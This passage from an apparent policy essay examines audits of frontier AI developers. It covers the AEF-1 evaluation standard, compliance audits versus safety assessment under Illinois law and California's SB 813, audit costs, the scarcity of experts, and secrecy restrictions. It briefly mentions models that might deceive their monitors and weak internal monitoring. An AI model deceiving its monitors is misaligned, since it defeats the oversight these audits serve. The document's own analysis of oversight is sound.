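AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a shorter, voluntary standard that covers evaluations in general rather than full audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators must be free to choose their own measures, ways of drawing out a model's abilities and criteria for success, so that they do not merely confirm the developer's approach. The evaluator and the developer should agree on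 clear terms for what the evaluator may see and do. Readers should be told who did the evaluation, what it covered, how access was limited and what restrictions applied to publication.

An evaluator can meet a disclosure standard by reporting that it had four days and saw very little. That disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't make the evaluation more thorough.

### When a company complies with a bad policy

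A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law or its own policy requires, while a risk assessment evaluates whether the result is safe. Suppose a developer's policy requires it to add safeguards once eight of its ten staff biologists think a model could help someone make a weapon. Seven think so, and the developer releases the model without the safeguards. An auditor would correctly report that the company followed its policy, but that finding would not settle whether the release was safe or whether seven biologists' concern should have been enough to require safeguards.

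The Illinois audit mainly concerns compliance. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, tests models and responds to the results, but the Act lets the developer choose the thresholds. Anthropic has already narrowed its threshold for novel weapons once. If it did so again under the Illinois law, an auditor would check that it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but that check would not establish that the new threshold is safe.

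The Act could also discourage ambitious promises. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a company that misses one deadline under a strict policy is in more legal danger than one that follows a vague policy perfectly.

The auditor checks compliance with only one section of the Act, which covers frameworks, public reports and the audit itself. The duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

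However, the audited section includes the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which lets a determined auditor examine the substance of a company's claims. An Illinois auditor could ask whether a statement like Anthropic's summary of its employee survey was materially misleading, and then whether the survey supported the company's conclusion at all. A less determined auditor could confirm only that the company carried out and published an assessment.

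An earlier version of California's SB 813 covered both audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis. The law that Newsom signed defines a covered audit only as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It still lets the state designate only auditors with expertise in assessing risk, a skill the covered audits may not require.

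Compliance audits are still useful. An auditor who compared OpenAI's written policy with what its staff did might have found the weak monitoring that two employees warned about, without judging how dangerous the models were. But checking whether Anthropic followed its own rules would not have replaced METR's review of the employee survey, which was a judgement about evidence.

### Cost, scarce experts and secrets

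Developers object that audits are expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even $1 million is a small sum for any company that Illinois covers. The estimates may leave out much of the time that the company's engineers would spend answering questions. Just before a launch, losing that time could hurt the company more than paying for the audit. States have to pay too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year.

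Developers can afford these sums, so the more serious problem is that they pay the auditor directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund, which the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would help start. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of running its law. It would be more independent for the legislature to add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state hire the auditors.

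The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above the 10^26 threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Illinois requires one audit per company rather than one per model, which reduces the number of audits but gives each auditor more to cover. Illinois also lets a firm qualify through experience "employing or contracting with" technical experts in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm could win the contract and hire a few specialists to do the difficult parts.

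*Frontier AI Auditing* favours such partnerships, provided that the lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit. It acknowledges that the lead might do little more than put its name on a subcontractor's work. It cites evidence that financial audits improve when lead auditors have to sign them, which supports Illinois's signature requirement. But a signature does not make up for missing knowledge, since an accountant who does not understand how a model might deceive its monitors can still sign honestly.

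A yearly audit also goes out of date quickly when few people are available to update it. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by fathomai, points out that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each finding lapse once the facts behind it change. Under the Illinois law, a developer can release several models between audits without waiting for the auditor.

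Developers also object that auditors could leak secrets or have them stolen. Companies in other industries already show outsiders sensitive records during merger negotiations, often in a "clean room" where a few people can read documents but not take them away. AI developers can do the same, or lend auditors monitored computers and divide the secrets among several teams. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that runs an evaluation without showing the model to the evaluator or the test questions to the developer, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

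Illinois lets a developer protect its secrets by forbidding its auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove anything from the building. These restrictions can weaken an audit, because the auditor may have to write the report from memory and a second auditor would have little to check it against. A developer could protect its secrets just as well by letting the auditor take full notes and locking them up on its own premises, with a neutral party holding the key. The Act requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but it does not require anyone to keep the auditor's notes.
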